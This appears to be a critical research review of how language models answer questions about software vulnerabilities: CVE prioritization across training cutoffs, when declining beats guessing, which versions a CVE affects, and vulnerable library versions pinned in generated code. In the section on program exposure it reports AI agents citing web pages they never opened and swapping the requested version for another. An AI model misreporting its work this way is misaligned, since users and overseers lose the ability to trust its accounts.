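Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, presented in February 2026 at a workshop of the NDSS security conference, they reported that three models tended to do better on vulnerabilities published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones.

The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024. The researchers drew 192 CVEs from before August 2023, within all three models' stated training cutoffs, and 192 from after November 1, 2023, outside them. The models answered four questions that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses to decide how urgent a vulnerability is: whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers could automate an attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how badly it would affect an organization's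 mission and people's wellbeing. The researchers tried twelve prompt styles and three fictional organizations, and ran each combination three times, making 124,416 queries in total. They took the right answers to the first three questions from CISA's labels and set the right answer to the fourth according to the organization in the prompt.

They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The average over all combinations of model, prompt and question was 0.393 before the cutoff and 0.437 after it. The best single combination, Gemini reasoning step by step about exploitation, rose from 0.77 to 0.82. Both differences are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages (−0.005 to 0.093) includes zero, with a p-value of 0.075. The test may still overstate the evidence for a difference, because it treats 144 combinations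 as independent when all of them come from the same three models and the same 384 vulnerabilities.

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that old training data interfered with the models' answers. Reports about a vulnerability change as attackers develop exploits and vendors issue patches, so a model may have absorbed several conflicting accounts of an older CVE. For a new CVE, it has only the prompt. This explanation is plausible and fits what Cheng and colleagues found about outdated copies in training data. But Al Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier work points to better results for CVEs from before the cutoff.

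Their experiment can't show whether conflicting memories were the cause, because the models did not have to remember anything. Every prompt contained the official description of the vulnerability. For 256 of the 384 CVEs the researchers added material from AttackerKB, a site where security professionals discuss vulnerabilities, and for 109 an advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys reports of flaws. For 20 they added the entry from CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, which is practically the answer to the question about exploitation. The training cutoff matters little when models judge text they are given. When Fayyazi and colleagues gave models wrong descriptions, the models depended on the supplied text for older and newer vulnerabilities alike.

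The two groups also contained different vulnerabilities, and the researchers did not match them by product, length of description or mix of right answers. Any of these differences could move an F1 score by a few hundredths, and one result in the paper's appendix suggests that they had some effect. On the question about mission and wellbeing, Gemini did worse on the vulnerabilities from after the cutoff with all twelve prompts. The right answer to that question depended on the imaginary organization, not on the CVE's history, so conflicting reports in the training data are unlikely to explain the drop.

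The stated cutoffs are another source of uncertainty. Pęzik and colleagues measured a drop for Claude 3 Haiku in January 2023, seven months before the cutoff that Al Haddad and colleagues used, so the model may have had little information about some of the CVEs in the "before" group. A clearer test would ask the same questions with and without the supplied text. If old reports do interfere, the text should improve answers about older CVEs less than answers about new ones.

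The paper's findings are compatible with those of *HalluCVE*, because a model can invent everything about a new CVE when given only its number and still assess the same CVE reasonably well when given a description.

### When declining is the better answer

For a person with only a number and an assistant that cannot search, what matters is whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed leads to a general rule for when it should. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost k points and declining score 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when

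p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With k = 9, the threshold rises to 90%. With k = 0, as in most tests, the model should always answer. For a CVE newer than the training data, p is close to zero, so the model should decline for almost any value of k.

Two assistants can get the same score on an ordinary test and differ greatly in how much harm they do. Each might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses at most of the rest while the other declines to answer most of them.

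| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 | −10 | −410 |
| Assistant B | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40 | 35 | −5 |

With k = 9, even B would have done slightly better by declining every question. It was right in 40 of the 45 cases it answered, or 89%, just short of the 90% it needed.

The right value of k depends on the user's situation. For someone who can open the CVE record in a minute, a refusal does little harm, while a false answer may leave a server exposed for months, so k should be high. The rule sets no penalty for declining, which is unfair to a user who has nowhere else to look. If declining loses d points, the threshold falls to (k − d)/(1 + k), which is 80% when k = 9 and d = 1.

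Real models differ about as much as A and B. In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, models declined between 13% (Gemma-3-4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions after their last measured drop, although all had the same instruction to write "I don't know" if they did not know. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and averaged 0.19 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong. The smaller models generally declined fewer questions.

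Further training can change this behavior. Mistral Small 3.2 declined almost every question about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. PLLuM, a Polish model built from it, received full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and zero on 81% of them. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the 20 full marks to guessing and grading errors. PLLuM would nevertheless score higher than Mistral on a test that counts only right answers.

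The most recent figures on declining come from Anthropic (2026), which tested its own models. It asked them factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often. Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones and rated it above Sonnet 5 but below the other Claude models tested. Whether Sonnet 5.5 is an improvement for a given user again depends on k. At k = 9, it would have to give more than nine extra right answers for each extra wrong one to be an improvement. The questions were not about CVEs, and nobody seems to have published how often the leading models of late 2026 decline when asked about a CVE newer than their training data.

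The threshold is only useful if a model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. *HalluCVE* found that models gave many of their invented answers with high confidence, and an invented answer given with 95% confidence will pass a 90% threshold. A model could instead decline to answer about any CVE newer than its training cutoff, but many models are wrong about their own cutoffs, often by a year or more, and the year in a CVE number is not always the year of publication.

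A model working from memory can't tell a CVE number published last week from a made-up one. Abdullah and colleagues warn that people could exploit this to spread false vulnerability reports. But a model trained to call every unfamiliar number fake would dismiss real vulnerabilities in the weeks when users most need to hear about them. In both cases, the safe reply is that the model doesn't recognize the number, that it may be newer than the model's training data, and that the user should check the CVE record.

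## Whether models can tell if a given version is affected

Most people who run software know its name and version before they hear of any CVE number, so they want to ask whether, say, OpenSSH 8.9p1 is vulnerable. Researchers have seldom asked ordinary chat assistants this. The only direct test seems to be a master's thesis from spring 2024, *Comparing Effectiveness and Efficiency of Large Language Models and Traditional Vulnerability Assessment*, in which Dzaeck gave several models a product and a version and asked for the matching CVEs. Of the 78 vulnerabilities that GPT-4 Turbo reported from memory, 70 were false alarms. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, but most supply source code or ask about a CVE already known.

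### The full list and the single check

The full question has three inputs: a product p, a version v and a date d. Let R(c, d) be the set of versions of p that contain vulnerability c, as far as anyone knows on date d. The right answer is the list

L(p, v, d) = {c : v ∈ R(c, d)}

which means every vulnerability whose affected range contains the version. The date matters because people keep finding flaws in old releases, so the list can grow while the software stays the same.

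A much easier yes-or-no question is whether v is in the range of one given CVE. A false alarm is then a "yes" for a version outside the range, and a missed vulnerability is a "no" for a version inside it. When the answer is a list of CVEs, a false alarm is a CVE that doesn't belong on the list, and a missed vulnerability is one wrongly left off. The same list can have many errors of both kinds. Researchers usually report precision, the share of reported items that are right, and recall, the share of right items that are reported.

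A model that is accurate when checking one CVE at a time can still produce a poor list of the CVEs that affect a version. In a made-up example, a product has 200 CVEs, 10 of which affect the user's version, and a model gets 95% of single checks right. If it checks all 200, it will on average find 9.5 of the 10 and raise 9.5 false alarms among the other 190, so about half of its list will be wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect list is about 1 in 28,500.

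### Where an answer can go wrong

The model first has to work out which product the user means. Redis is a database server, for example, but "redis" on PyPI is a Python package for connecting to it, with its own version numbers. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) describes the mapping between the NVD's product names and registry names as often ambiguous or incomplete. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) describes this mapping problem as a well-documented cause of both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities in conventional scanners.

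Next, the model has to put version strings in order. Version 2.10 comes after 2.9, but sorting them as text puts 2.10 first. Pre-releases are harder. Version 1.4.0-alpha.1 comes before 1.4.0, so a range that ends just before 1.4.0 should include it, but Mandl and colleagues note that some scanners ignore pre-releases unless the advisory names them. Two scanners can therefore give different results for the same package, even when they use the same advisory.

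The model also needs the affected range for the right release branch, as the Log4j flaws showed, including the version where that range starts. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, had a memory flaw that first appeared in version 9.1 and was fixed in 9.2, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-25136* (2023). A model that has learned only "fixed in 9.2" will wrongly report every version before 9.1 as affected.

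Finally, a program can contain a vulnerable library without exposing the flaw. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MongoDB 8.2.6, a database that includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli. MongoDB's default settings compress network messages with three other methods, so an attacker can't reach the flaw unless somebody turns Brotli on. A list of affected components should include the Brotli flaw, but a user who asks "am I at risk?" should be told that the default settings don't expose it. *VulCPE* (2025) found that 14.56% of NVD entries depend on a particular configuration, which the NVD expresses by joining product names with AND and OR.

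### An old version number with a new fix

Linux distributions often patch an old version of a program instead of moving users to a new one, which might behave differently and break other software. They copy the fix into the old code and change only the last part of the package's version number. Anyone who compares the main version number with the affected range will then wrongly conclude that the patched package is vulnerable.

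For example, the official description of CVE-2023-28531 on Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-28531* (2023) lists OpenSSH 8.9 as the earliest affected version and 9.3 as the first without the flaw. Ubuntu 22.04 ships OpenSSH 8.9p1, which is in the affected range. But on December 19, 2023, Ubuntu patched the flaw in package version 1:8.9p1-3ubuntu0.5 (Ubuntu, 2023). Here "8.9p1" is the OpenSSH version and "3ubuntu0.5" is Ubuntu's own revision. Revision 3ubuntu0.6 is therefore also safe from this flaw, although its OpenSSH version is still 8.9p1.

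The correct comparison is between Ubuntu's package version and Ubuntu's range of affected versions. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2023-28531* (2023) gives 1:8.9p1-3ubuntu0.5 as the fixed release, and Snyk's *CVE-2023-28531 Affecting openssh package* (2023), from a company that sells a scanner, warns that the versions in the official description do not apply to Ubuntu's package. However, the OSV range starts too early, at "0", so it includes Ubuntu packages of OpenSSH 8.4 and 8.7, which are older than the flaw.

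The flaw matters only to people who combine agent forwarding, smartcard keys and a restriction on which servers may use those keys. Ubuntu therefore gives it low priority, although its CVSS score is 9.8. An assistant that compares only the main version numbers would wrongly tell the owner of a patched server that it has a critical vulnerability. If a user mentions only "OpenSSH 8.9p1", that isn't enough to determine whether the server is affected, so the assistant should ask for the distribution and the full package version.

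### Answers from memory and from supplied records

Dzaeck randomly selected 100 CVE records published up to April 2024 for software that a network scan can detect, such as web servers and databases. The models received the product name and the version from each record's version field, and had to return every matching CVE. The prompt gave them a set reply to use when they found nothing, so they did not have to invent an answer. GPT-4 compared each reply with the official description, and Dzaeck then checked the results by hand.

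Two models answered from memory. The others could search an index of CVE records built with either Microsoft's Azure AI Search or LlamaIndex, a free toolkit.

| Model | Source of answers | Right | False alarms | Missed | Correctly cleared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Memory | 8 | 70 | 29 | 1 | 10% |
| Mistral Large | Memory | 11 | 32 | 65 | 39 | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LlamaIndex | 33 | 35 | 51 | 6 | 49% |
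| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Azure AI Search | 97 | 21 | 22 | 70 | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Azure AI Search | 124 | 5 | 29 | 30 | 96% |

The result from memory is unsurprising, because in 2023 GPT-3.5 could rarely name the products a CVE affected. Old training data is unlikely to explain much of it, since Dzaeck sampled from the whole CVE database and most of those records were probably old enough to have been in the models' training data. The same GPT-4 Turbo model raised few false alarms when it was given good records.

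The exact figures are less reliable. The rows total between 108 and 210 judgments, so the models were not graded on identical sets. For GPT-3.5, the thesis reports 53 false alarms in its text but 21 in its table. The "missed" column is the least reliable because Dzaeck had no complete list of right answers. It counts cases where a model wrongly denied that a version was vulnerable, not every CVE it left out, so a model that named only one of twenty real CVEs could have scored one hit and no misses.

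The test was also easy in one respect. Many of the versions came from descriptions of the form "before 1.8.0", so the models had to tell whether a version was the fixed release or an earlier one. But Dzaeck found no test versions between the start and end of a range, so the test did not cover late starts or parallel branches. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026.

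*OmniVul*, by Kandalam and colleagues, comes closest to testing this, with 46,000 questions and answers about 2,000 Linux kernel CVEs, but it doesn't test whether models know which CVEs affect a given version. Even with web search, the five models identified a CVE from its faulty code on the first guess just under half the time. Once they had identified a CVE, they answered 23 questions about it, again with search results in the prompt. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers that GPT-4o had drawn from collected documents.

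The models averaged between 1.55 and 1.83 on which versions contained the patch, on a scale where a 2 means that only 20% to 40% of an answer's claims were right. They did better on which versions attackers could exploit (2.13 to 2.83), and all of them scored above 4 on whether an attack works remotely. Versions were among their worst subjects even when they had the right CVE and some search results. The kernel is a hard test because its developers maintain many branches and distributions patch their own copies. Some answers may also have lost points for naming a correct fix on a different branch from the one in the reference. But when Kandalam and colleagues read a sample of mitigation answers themselves, they also found wrong Linux versions, and in some cases different models gave conflicting upgrade advice for the same CVE.

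Special training does not remove the problem either. The model in *CVE-LLM* (2025) was trained to assess vulnerabilities in medical devices, but its written assessments sometimes left out or made up affected versions and recommended updates.

### Working out the range from source code

Advisories often give the fixed release but not the version that introduced the flaw, so researchers try to recover the whole range from a project's code history. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, define the task as taking a vulnerability and all released versions of a project, and finding the versions that still contain the vulnerable logic. A user starts with a version rather than a vulnerability, but a tool that could do this task for every CVE would also answer the user's question.

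Many such tools build on SZZ, a method from 2005. SZZ starts from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the flaw, then finds the earlier commit that last changed the lines the fix deleted. All releases between the two commits count as affected. The basic method has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing safety check, and 21% of the patches Chen and colleagues collected only added lines.

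LLM4SZZ is a version of the method that uses a language model to pick out the relevant lines and judge which commit introduced the flaw. Chen and colleagues compared it with 11 other tools on 1,128 CVEs in nine C and C++ projects. With Llama 3.1 70B, LLM4SZZ found exactly the right set of affected versions for 40.7% of the CVEs. The best tool, VCCFinder from 2015, found the right set for 44.9% without using a language model. LLM4SZZ missed at least one affected version for 41% of the CVEs.

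Chen and colleagues examined 100 cases to see why. LLM4SZZ's language model helped it find the relevant code, and it chose the wrong lines in 28 cases, compared with 49 for tools that use simple rules. But it often misjudged which commit had introduced the flaw, and it traced each line back only one step, although 30 of the 100 cases needed more. Most tools also did worse on projects with several release branches, where developers often have to write the same fix differently for each branch. People also find these judgments hard. Two experienced annotators spent about half an hour on each CVE and at first disagreed on 12% of them.

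For a newer comparison, *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (November 2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which versions were affected by 101 flaws in the network tool tcpdump and 125 in the text editor Vim. The table gives the recall and precision of four tools, counted over individual versions.

| Tool | Language model | tcpdump: recall | tcpdump: precision | Vim: recall | Vim: precision |
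|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | None | 70% | 98% | 81% | 98% |
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-4o mini | 59% | 99% | 75% | 98% |
| Vercation | GPT-5 mini | 82% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| D-SZZ | None | 95% | 94% | 92% | 97% |

D-SZZ is Qi and colleagues' own tool, so others need to confirm its lead. It traces the code that uses the variables a fix checks or corrects. Qi and colleagues have less of a stake in how the other three compare. Among those, the original SZZ found more of the affected versions than LLM4SZZ in both projects. LLM4SZZ hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed many vulnerable versions because it tended to trace the vulnerability to a commit too close to the fix. When GPT-4 Turbo answered from memory, its errors were mostly false alarms. Whether a language model leans towards false alarms or misses therefore depends on the task and the tool around it.

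The models in these tools are small or old. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) used a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, as an agent that could explore the code history. The agent beat every SZZ variant in the comparison on all datasets. LLM4SZZ still did worse than the agent when it ran on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the freedom to explore seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. The test covered bugs in general, and the agent only had to find the commit that introduced each bug, not list the affected releases. Without the fix's message and code changes, the agent did worse than SZZ.

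Models can also try to judge code without a fix to start from. When Kandalam and colleagues asked whether samples of kernel code were vulnerable, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 363 of 400 vulnerable samples, but it also flagged 121 of 122 safe ones. It still got the highest score of the five models because most of the samples were vulnerable. Llama 3.3 instead judged most of the vulnerable code safe.

### Whether the program is exposed

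In November 2026, Barsch and colleagues tested the strongest models that have published results on this kind of task. They gave AI agents the source code of a program and one of its libraries, and asked whether a flaw in the library put the program at risk. The 54 cases were split equally among flaws that attackers could exploit through the program, flaws that they could not, and libraries with no known vulnerability.

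Barsch and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on affected and unaffected programs. Answering "affected" every time would score 0.5. Working alone, the agents scored between 0.556 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 0.667 (Qwen 3.8). With so few cases, the ranking may be partly luck, but none was reliable.

The agents did fairly well on flaws that attackers could not reach. They did worse on libraries with no known vulnerability, where most agents hedged or reported a vulnerability that did not exist. Barsch and colleagues suspect that developers train models to find bugs, which makes the models less likely to answer that nothing is wrong. Some agents also switched from the version in the prompt to a newer, fixed one, and some cited web pages they had never opened.

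Checking the agent's claims helped a good deal. In the best setup, four other models compared each claim with a log of what the agent had done and sent back corrections. This raised Qwen 3.8's score to 0.819, which still leaves roughly one case in five wrong.

### Comparison with conventional scanners

A conventional scanner reads an inventory of installed components and searches a database for CVEs that match each one, as *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) describes. Because it looks up CVEs instead of recalling them, it can't invent one the way a language model can. It is still subject to every problem with product names and version ranges, and different scanners often disagree about the same software.

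Scanners also tend to check only the version number. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested whether programs called the vulnerable code, which cut the alerts needing human inspection from 113 to 42. Barsch and colleagues cite a similar tool, VulTracer, which removed 94% of the false alarms from npm's built-in scanner, and neither method relies on a chat assistant's judgment.

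Dzaeck also ran the only direct comparison between a scanner and a language model. He set up three servers with deliberately vulnerable software and scanned them with Nessus, a widely used commercial scanner, and with his own system, AISecNet. AISecNet gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo the results of a network scan, text from the servers' web pages and the searchable index of CVE records. According to his tables, AISecNet identified the expected CVE for 19 of the 23 installed programs, and Nessus did so for 6.

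Two of those 19 come from the OpenSSH false alarm. AISecNet reported CVE-2023-28531 on two servers, and Dzaeck counted both reports as correct. But his scans show that the servers ran "OpenSSH 8.9p1 Ubuntu 3ubuntu0.6", one revision later than Ubuntu's fix. He marked Nessus down twice for not reporting the flaw, although Nessus had failed to detect the OpenSSH version and so may have been right by accident. Without these two entries, AISecNet scores 17 out of 21 and Nessus scores 6.

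That is still a wide lead, but the test favored AISecNet in other ways. Dzaeck meant every program on his list to be vulnerable and included no repaired ones, so a system that flagged every program as vulnerable would have done well. He also ran AISecNet several times and adjusted its prompt along the way.

Much of AISecNet's advantage came from identifying the software. Nessus didn't detect phpMyAdmin, a database tool, while AISecNet found its name and version in the text of a web page. Language models are good at picking such details out of messy text. Once the product and full package version are known, an ordinary program can compare them with the affected ranges the same way every time.

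## Which library versions models choose when they write code

People who ask an assistant for a working script seldom mention security. But if the script specifies exact library versions, those versions amount to security advice, because a user who installs them also installs their flaws. In an example from *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model solved a programming task and pinned the encryption library cryptography to version 41.0.3. That version installs without an error, so nothing warns the user about its seven known CVEs.

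Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between March and May 2026. When the models wrote version numbers beside imports, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks had at least one library version with a known CVE. Some of that exposure comes from the researchers' counting rules, but for the leading models most of it seems real. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the replacements.

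### How PinTrace works

Wang and colleagues' test set, PinTrace, contains 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. Each has an accepted answer whose code imports at least one outside library. The researchers kept only libraries with at least one vulnerability listed in OSV, so that every task could lead to a vulnerable version. They also balanced the sample to keep a few popular libraries from dominating it. The tasks cover 267 libraries, although pandas still appears in 142 tasks and numpy in 123.

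Each model answered every question in two formats. In the "inline" format, it had to put a version in a comment beside each import. In the "explicit" format, it had to supply a requirements.txt file, which lists the packages for Python's installer, pip, to install. Pip does not read comments in code, so an inline version has an effect only if the user or a coding tool installs it.

A program then extracted the libraries and versions from each answer, checked on PyPI whether each version existed, and looked it up in an index built from OSV's records. For each model and format, let L be all the library uses in the answers, S the uses for which the model wrote a version, V the uses whose version exists on PyPI, and U the members of V whose version has at least one known CVE. The main rates are

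specification rate = |S| / |L|

library vulnerability rate = |U| / |V|

task exposure = (tasks with at least one member of U) / 1,000

Task exposure is usually the higher of the last two measures, because one vulnerable library exposes the whole task. If a script used two libraries, and each independently had a 40% chance of being a vulnerable version, the script would have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

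### Results for versions beside imports

The table gives the inline results. An asterisk marks a training cutoff that the researchers got by asking the model, because its developer had not published one.

| Model | Training cutoff | Specification rate | Library vulnerability rate | Task exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 95.18% | 40.51% | 46.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 88.43% | 38.58% | 50.50% |
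| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 91.26% | 42.13% | 50.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | May 2025* | 70.26% | 40.76% | 54.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024* | 71.89% | 45.78% | 55.70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026* | 94.16% | 40.35% | 50.40% |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024* | 62.29% | 37.60% | 51.70% |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024* | 26.83% | 32.85% | 36.70% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | June 2024* | 91.15% | 45.42% | 52.10% |
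| Llama-4-Scout | August 2024 | 57.92% | 38.59% | 51.70% |

Apart from Qwen3-30B, all the models exposed between 46% and 56% of tasks, whichever company built them. They also tended to choose the same versions, so a flaw in a commonly chosen version ends up in many unrelated programs. When they gave a version for requests, a library for fetching web pages, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the library has more than 50 published versions. Version 4.2.0 made up 43% of the versions given for the web framework Django, and 1.24.3 made up 43% of those given for numpy.

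Depending on the model, 62.75% to 74.51% of the vulnerable versions had a high or critical severity rating. Wang and colleagues contrast this with OSV's records for Python packages, of which only 28.90% are high or critical. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts versions and the second counts vulnerabilities. If a version takes the rating of its worst CVE, as seems likely, then any one of the seven CVEs in cryptography 41.0.3 could give it a high rating.

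The models behaved quite differently when they wrote a requirements file. Although the prompt asked for versions, GPT-5.4 gave one for only 6.45% of library uses, and the highest rate was Qwen3-30B's 59.19%. Task exposure in this format ranged from 21.80% to 44.30%, which is lower than in the inline format but surprisingly high given that the models mostly left versions out.

### Vulnerable versions that the models never wrote

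When a model gave no version for a library, Wang and colleagues assigned the latest release on PyPI as of February 2026 and included it in both vulnerability rates. This is a reasonable stand-in for what pip would have installed that month, but the model did not choose the version. In the explicit format, GPT-5.4 wrote only 176 versions, but they counted 427 vulnerable ones, so they must have assigned at least 251 of those themselves.

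The rule also affected the inline results. According to the paper, the vulnerable version the models agreed on most was Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. But Django (2026) released 6.0.1 on January 6, 2026, after the cutoffs of nine of the models and in the same month as the tenth model's cutoff.

The nine models are much more likely to have left out the Django version, which the rule then filled in as 6.0.1, than to have guessed it. Models do sometimes guess at version numbers newer than their training data, but guessing can't explain this case. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 wrote no version released after its cutoff, and that the most widespread version newer than a model's cutoff was numpy 2.2.5, which six models wrote. Django 6.0.1 would have been more widespread if nine models had written it.

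Dates also explain why this release counts as vulnerable. On February 3, Django announced six CVEs affecting version 6.0 and released 6.0.2 to fix them. The study's vulnerability data apparently included those CVEs, but its list of releases did not yet include 6.0.2. Anyone who installed Django the next day without naming a version would have received 6.0.2.

Flask 3.1.2, which appears for at least nine models, fits the same pattern. Flask's changelog dates that release to August 19, 2025, and the next one, 3.1.3, to February 18, 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026), published three days later, describes a flaw in 3.1.2 and earlier versions with a severity score of just 2.3. The list of releases thus seems to be at least two weeks older than the vulnerability data, so a release looks vulnerable if its flaw was disclosed and fixed in between. The models also appear to agree with each other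 because the rule gives them all the same version.

For five models, a minimum can be calculated for the number of exposed tasks that the rule cannot explain. GPT-5.4 left 115 library uses without a version in the inline format, so the rule alone can account for at most 115 of its 462 exposed tasks. At least 347 must contain a vulnerable version that GPT-5.4 wrote.

| Model | Library uses without a version | Exposed tasks | Exposed through a version the model wrote |
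|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 141 | 504 | at least 363 |
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | 462 | at least 347 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 197 | 507 | at least 310 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 224 | 521 | at least 297 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 328 | 505 | at least 177 |

The true numbers are probably much closer to the reported ones. In the explicit format, GPT-5.4 gave no version for 2,552 library uses. Even if all 427 vulnerable versions in that format came from the rule, only 17% of the releases it assigned would have been vulnerable. At that rate, the rule would account for about 20 of the 827 vulnerable versions in GPT-5.4's inline results.

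The other five models have no such minimum because they left more library uses without a version than they had exposed tasks. At the same 17% rate, the rule would account for about 330 of the 565 vulnerable versions counted for Qwen3-30B, so the bottom of the headline range, 36.70%, is a poor measure of the versions this model wrote. All these estimates are rough, partly because the paper's counts disagree. The per-model figures add up to 9,156 vulnerable versions, while the text gives a total of 6,378.

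PinTrace's choice of libraries also raised its rates. Its tasks left out libraries with no recorded vulnerabilities, for which any published version would count as safe. Ordinary Python code uses many such libraries, so the rates don't apply to all the Python code that a model writes. They also don't show whether an attacker could exploit the flaws through the program.

The age of the release list may also have distorted a finding about repairs. Wang and colleagues report that only 63 of the 1,289 distinct vulnerable versions had a CVE-free alternative with the same major version (the first part of the version number). By that count, a developer would nearly always need a major upgrade, which often breaks existing code. However, Django also released 4.2.28 on February 3, with fixes for the same six CVEs. Someone whose script pins 4.2.0, the version models chose most often, could get those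 fixes without a major upgrade.

### Why the models choose old versions

For most of these vulnerabilities, the models' version choices cannot be explained by reports appearing too late to be in the training data. Wang and colleagues listed the distinct CVEs in each model's inline results and found that between 72.27% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 91.37% (Qwen3.5-397B) had become public before the model's training cutoff. More recent training data could at best have informed the models about the remaining 9% to 28%.

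The share of CVEs that were public before the models' cutoffs is probably even higher among the versions the models actually wrote, because the rule for missing versions added CVEs from February 2026, after every cutoff. Six of the cutoffs also came from the models themselves, and Pęzik and colleagues found that the dates models give are usually too early. The percentages count each CVE once, however often the affected version appears, so they are not shares of all exposures.

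The library requests is a clearer example than Django because the models actually wrote the version number. OSV's *CVE-2024-35195* (2024) describes a flaw in versions before 2.32.0. If a program's first request to a server turns off the check of the server's identity, later requests on the same connection skip the check too, even if the program asks for it. The record dates from May 20, 2024, before the cutoffs of nine of the ten models, yet they still chose 2.31.0 most often. Many scripts never turn the check off, so this flaw does not affect them, but there is no apparent reason to recommend 2.31.0 over the fixed release.

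Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to how often each version appears in the training text. A version released two years before the training cutoff has had more time to collect mentions in tutorials, forum answers and requirements files than one released three months before. A model trained to predict text will tend to write the version number that most often follows the library's name. People have also had more time to find flaws in older versions, so the versions most common in the training text are often those with the most known CVEs.

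The release dates fit this account. The median version in the inline results was 9 to 31 months older than the training cutoff, depending on the model. This gap varies mostly because the cutoffs differ. Qwen3.5-397B's self-reported cutoff was January 2026 and Kimi-K2.5's was April 2024, but their median versions date from June and July 2023. The medians for the two Qwen3 models date from March and May 2023. Later training data had not led these models to choose newer versions.

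Kimi-K2.5's nine-month lag may be far too short. It is based on a training cutoff 21 months before the model's January 2026 release, which would be unusual. If the real cutoff was later, the lag is longer, and some of the 95 "future" versions that the model supposedly guessed may have been in its training data.

Old training data is therefore a cause, even though the training text probably also included the newer releases and many of the CVE reports. The older material outweighed them, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia articles. PinTrace doesn't test this explanation directly, because nobody counted how often each version appears in the ten models' training text. The questions may also have contributed. Three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and any code or error messages they include from that time could lead a model towards an old version.

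To avoid a vulnerable version, a model also has to connect the version number with a CVE while it is writing code. Models were poor at connecting the two even when Dzaeck asked them directly. In PinTrace, telling models only to avoid versions with known CVEs barely helped, but giving them safe version numbers helped a lot.

Models also tend to favour older options when they choose between libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) compared established libraries with newer ones whose popularity on GitHub was growing faster. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, never chose Polars, a data library from 2020, and used the web framework FastAPI in only 9% of the relevant answers. An older library isn't necessarily a worse choice, and popularity on GitHub doesn't measure quality. But the result makes it less likely that the bias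 towards old versions comes only from how PinTrace asked for version numbers.

### Fabricated versions and invented packages

Wang and colleagues found that the models' inline answers included 2,757 versions that never existed. A common one was 4.8.0 for the image-processing library opencv-python. The library's real versions have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, but several models left off the last part.

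The paper gives conflicting accounts of what it divides by to get the validity rate, the share of versions that exist:

- The formula in its methods section divides by all library uses, including those without a version.
- The caption of its results table divides by the versions that the models wrote. On this basis, 79.39% to 91.29% of inline versions exist.
- Its discussion of the results counts 2,998 invalid entries among 26,691 inline library uses, or 11.23%. Besides the fabricated versions, these include 241 package names that the program could not find on PyPI.

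The numbers in the table fit its caption. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote 176 versions in its requirements files, and 174 of 176 is the reported 98.86%. The choice of denominator matters most for Qwen3-30B. Its share of invalid entries is the lowest of any model when measured against all library uses (7.32%), but the highest when measured against the versions it wrote (20.61%), because it wrote so few. Across all ten models, the specification rates imply about 20,000 written versions in the inline format, and 2,757 of them (14%) were fabricated.

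A made-up version number is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. Pip stops with an error when it can't find the version, and only the package's owners could publish a release with that number.

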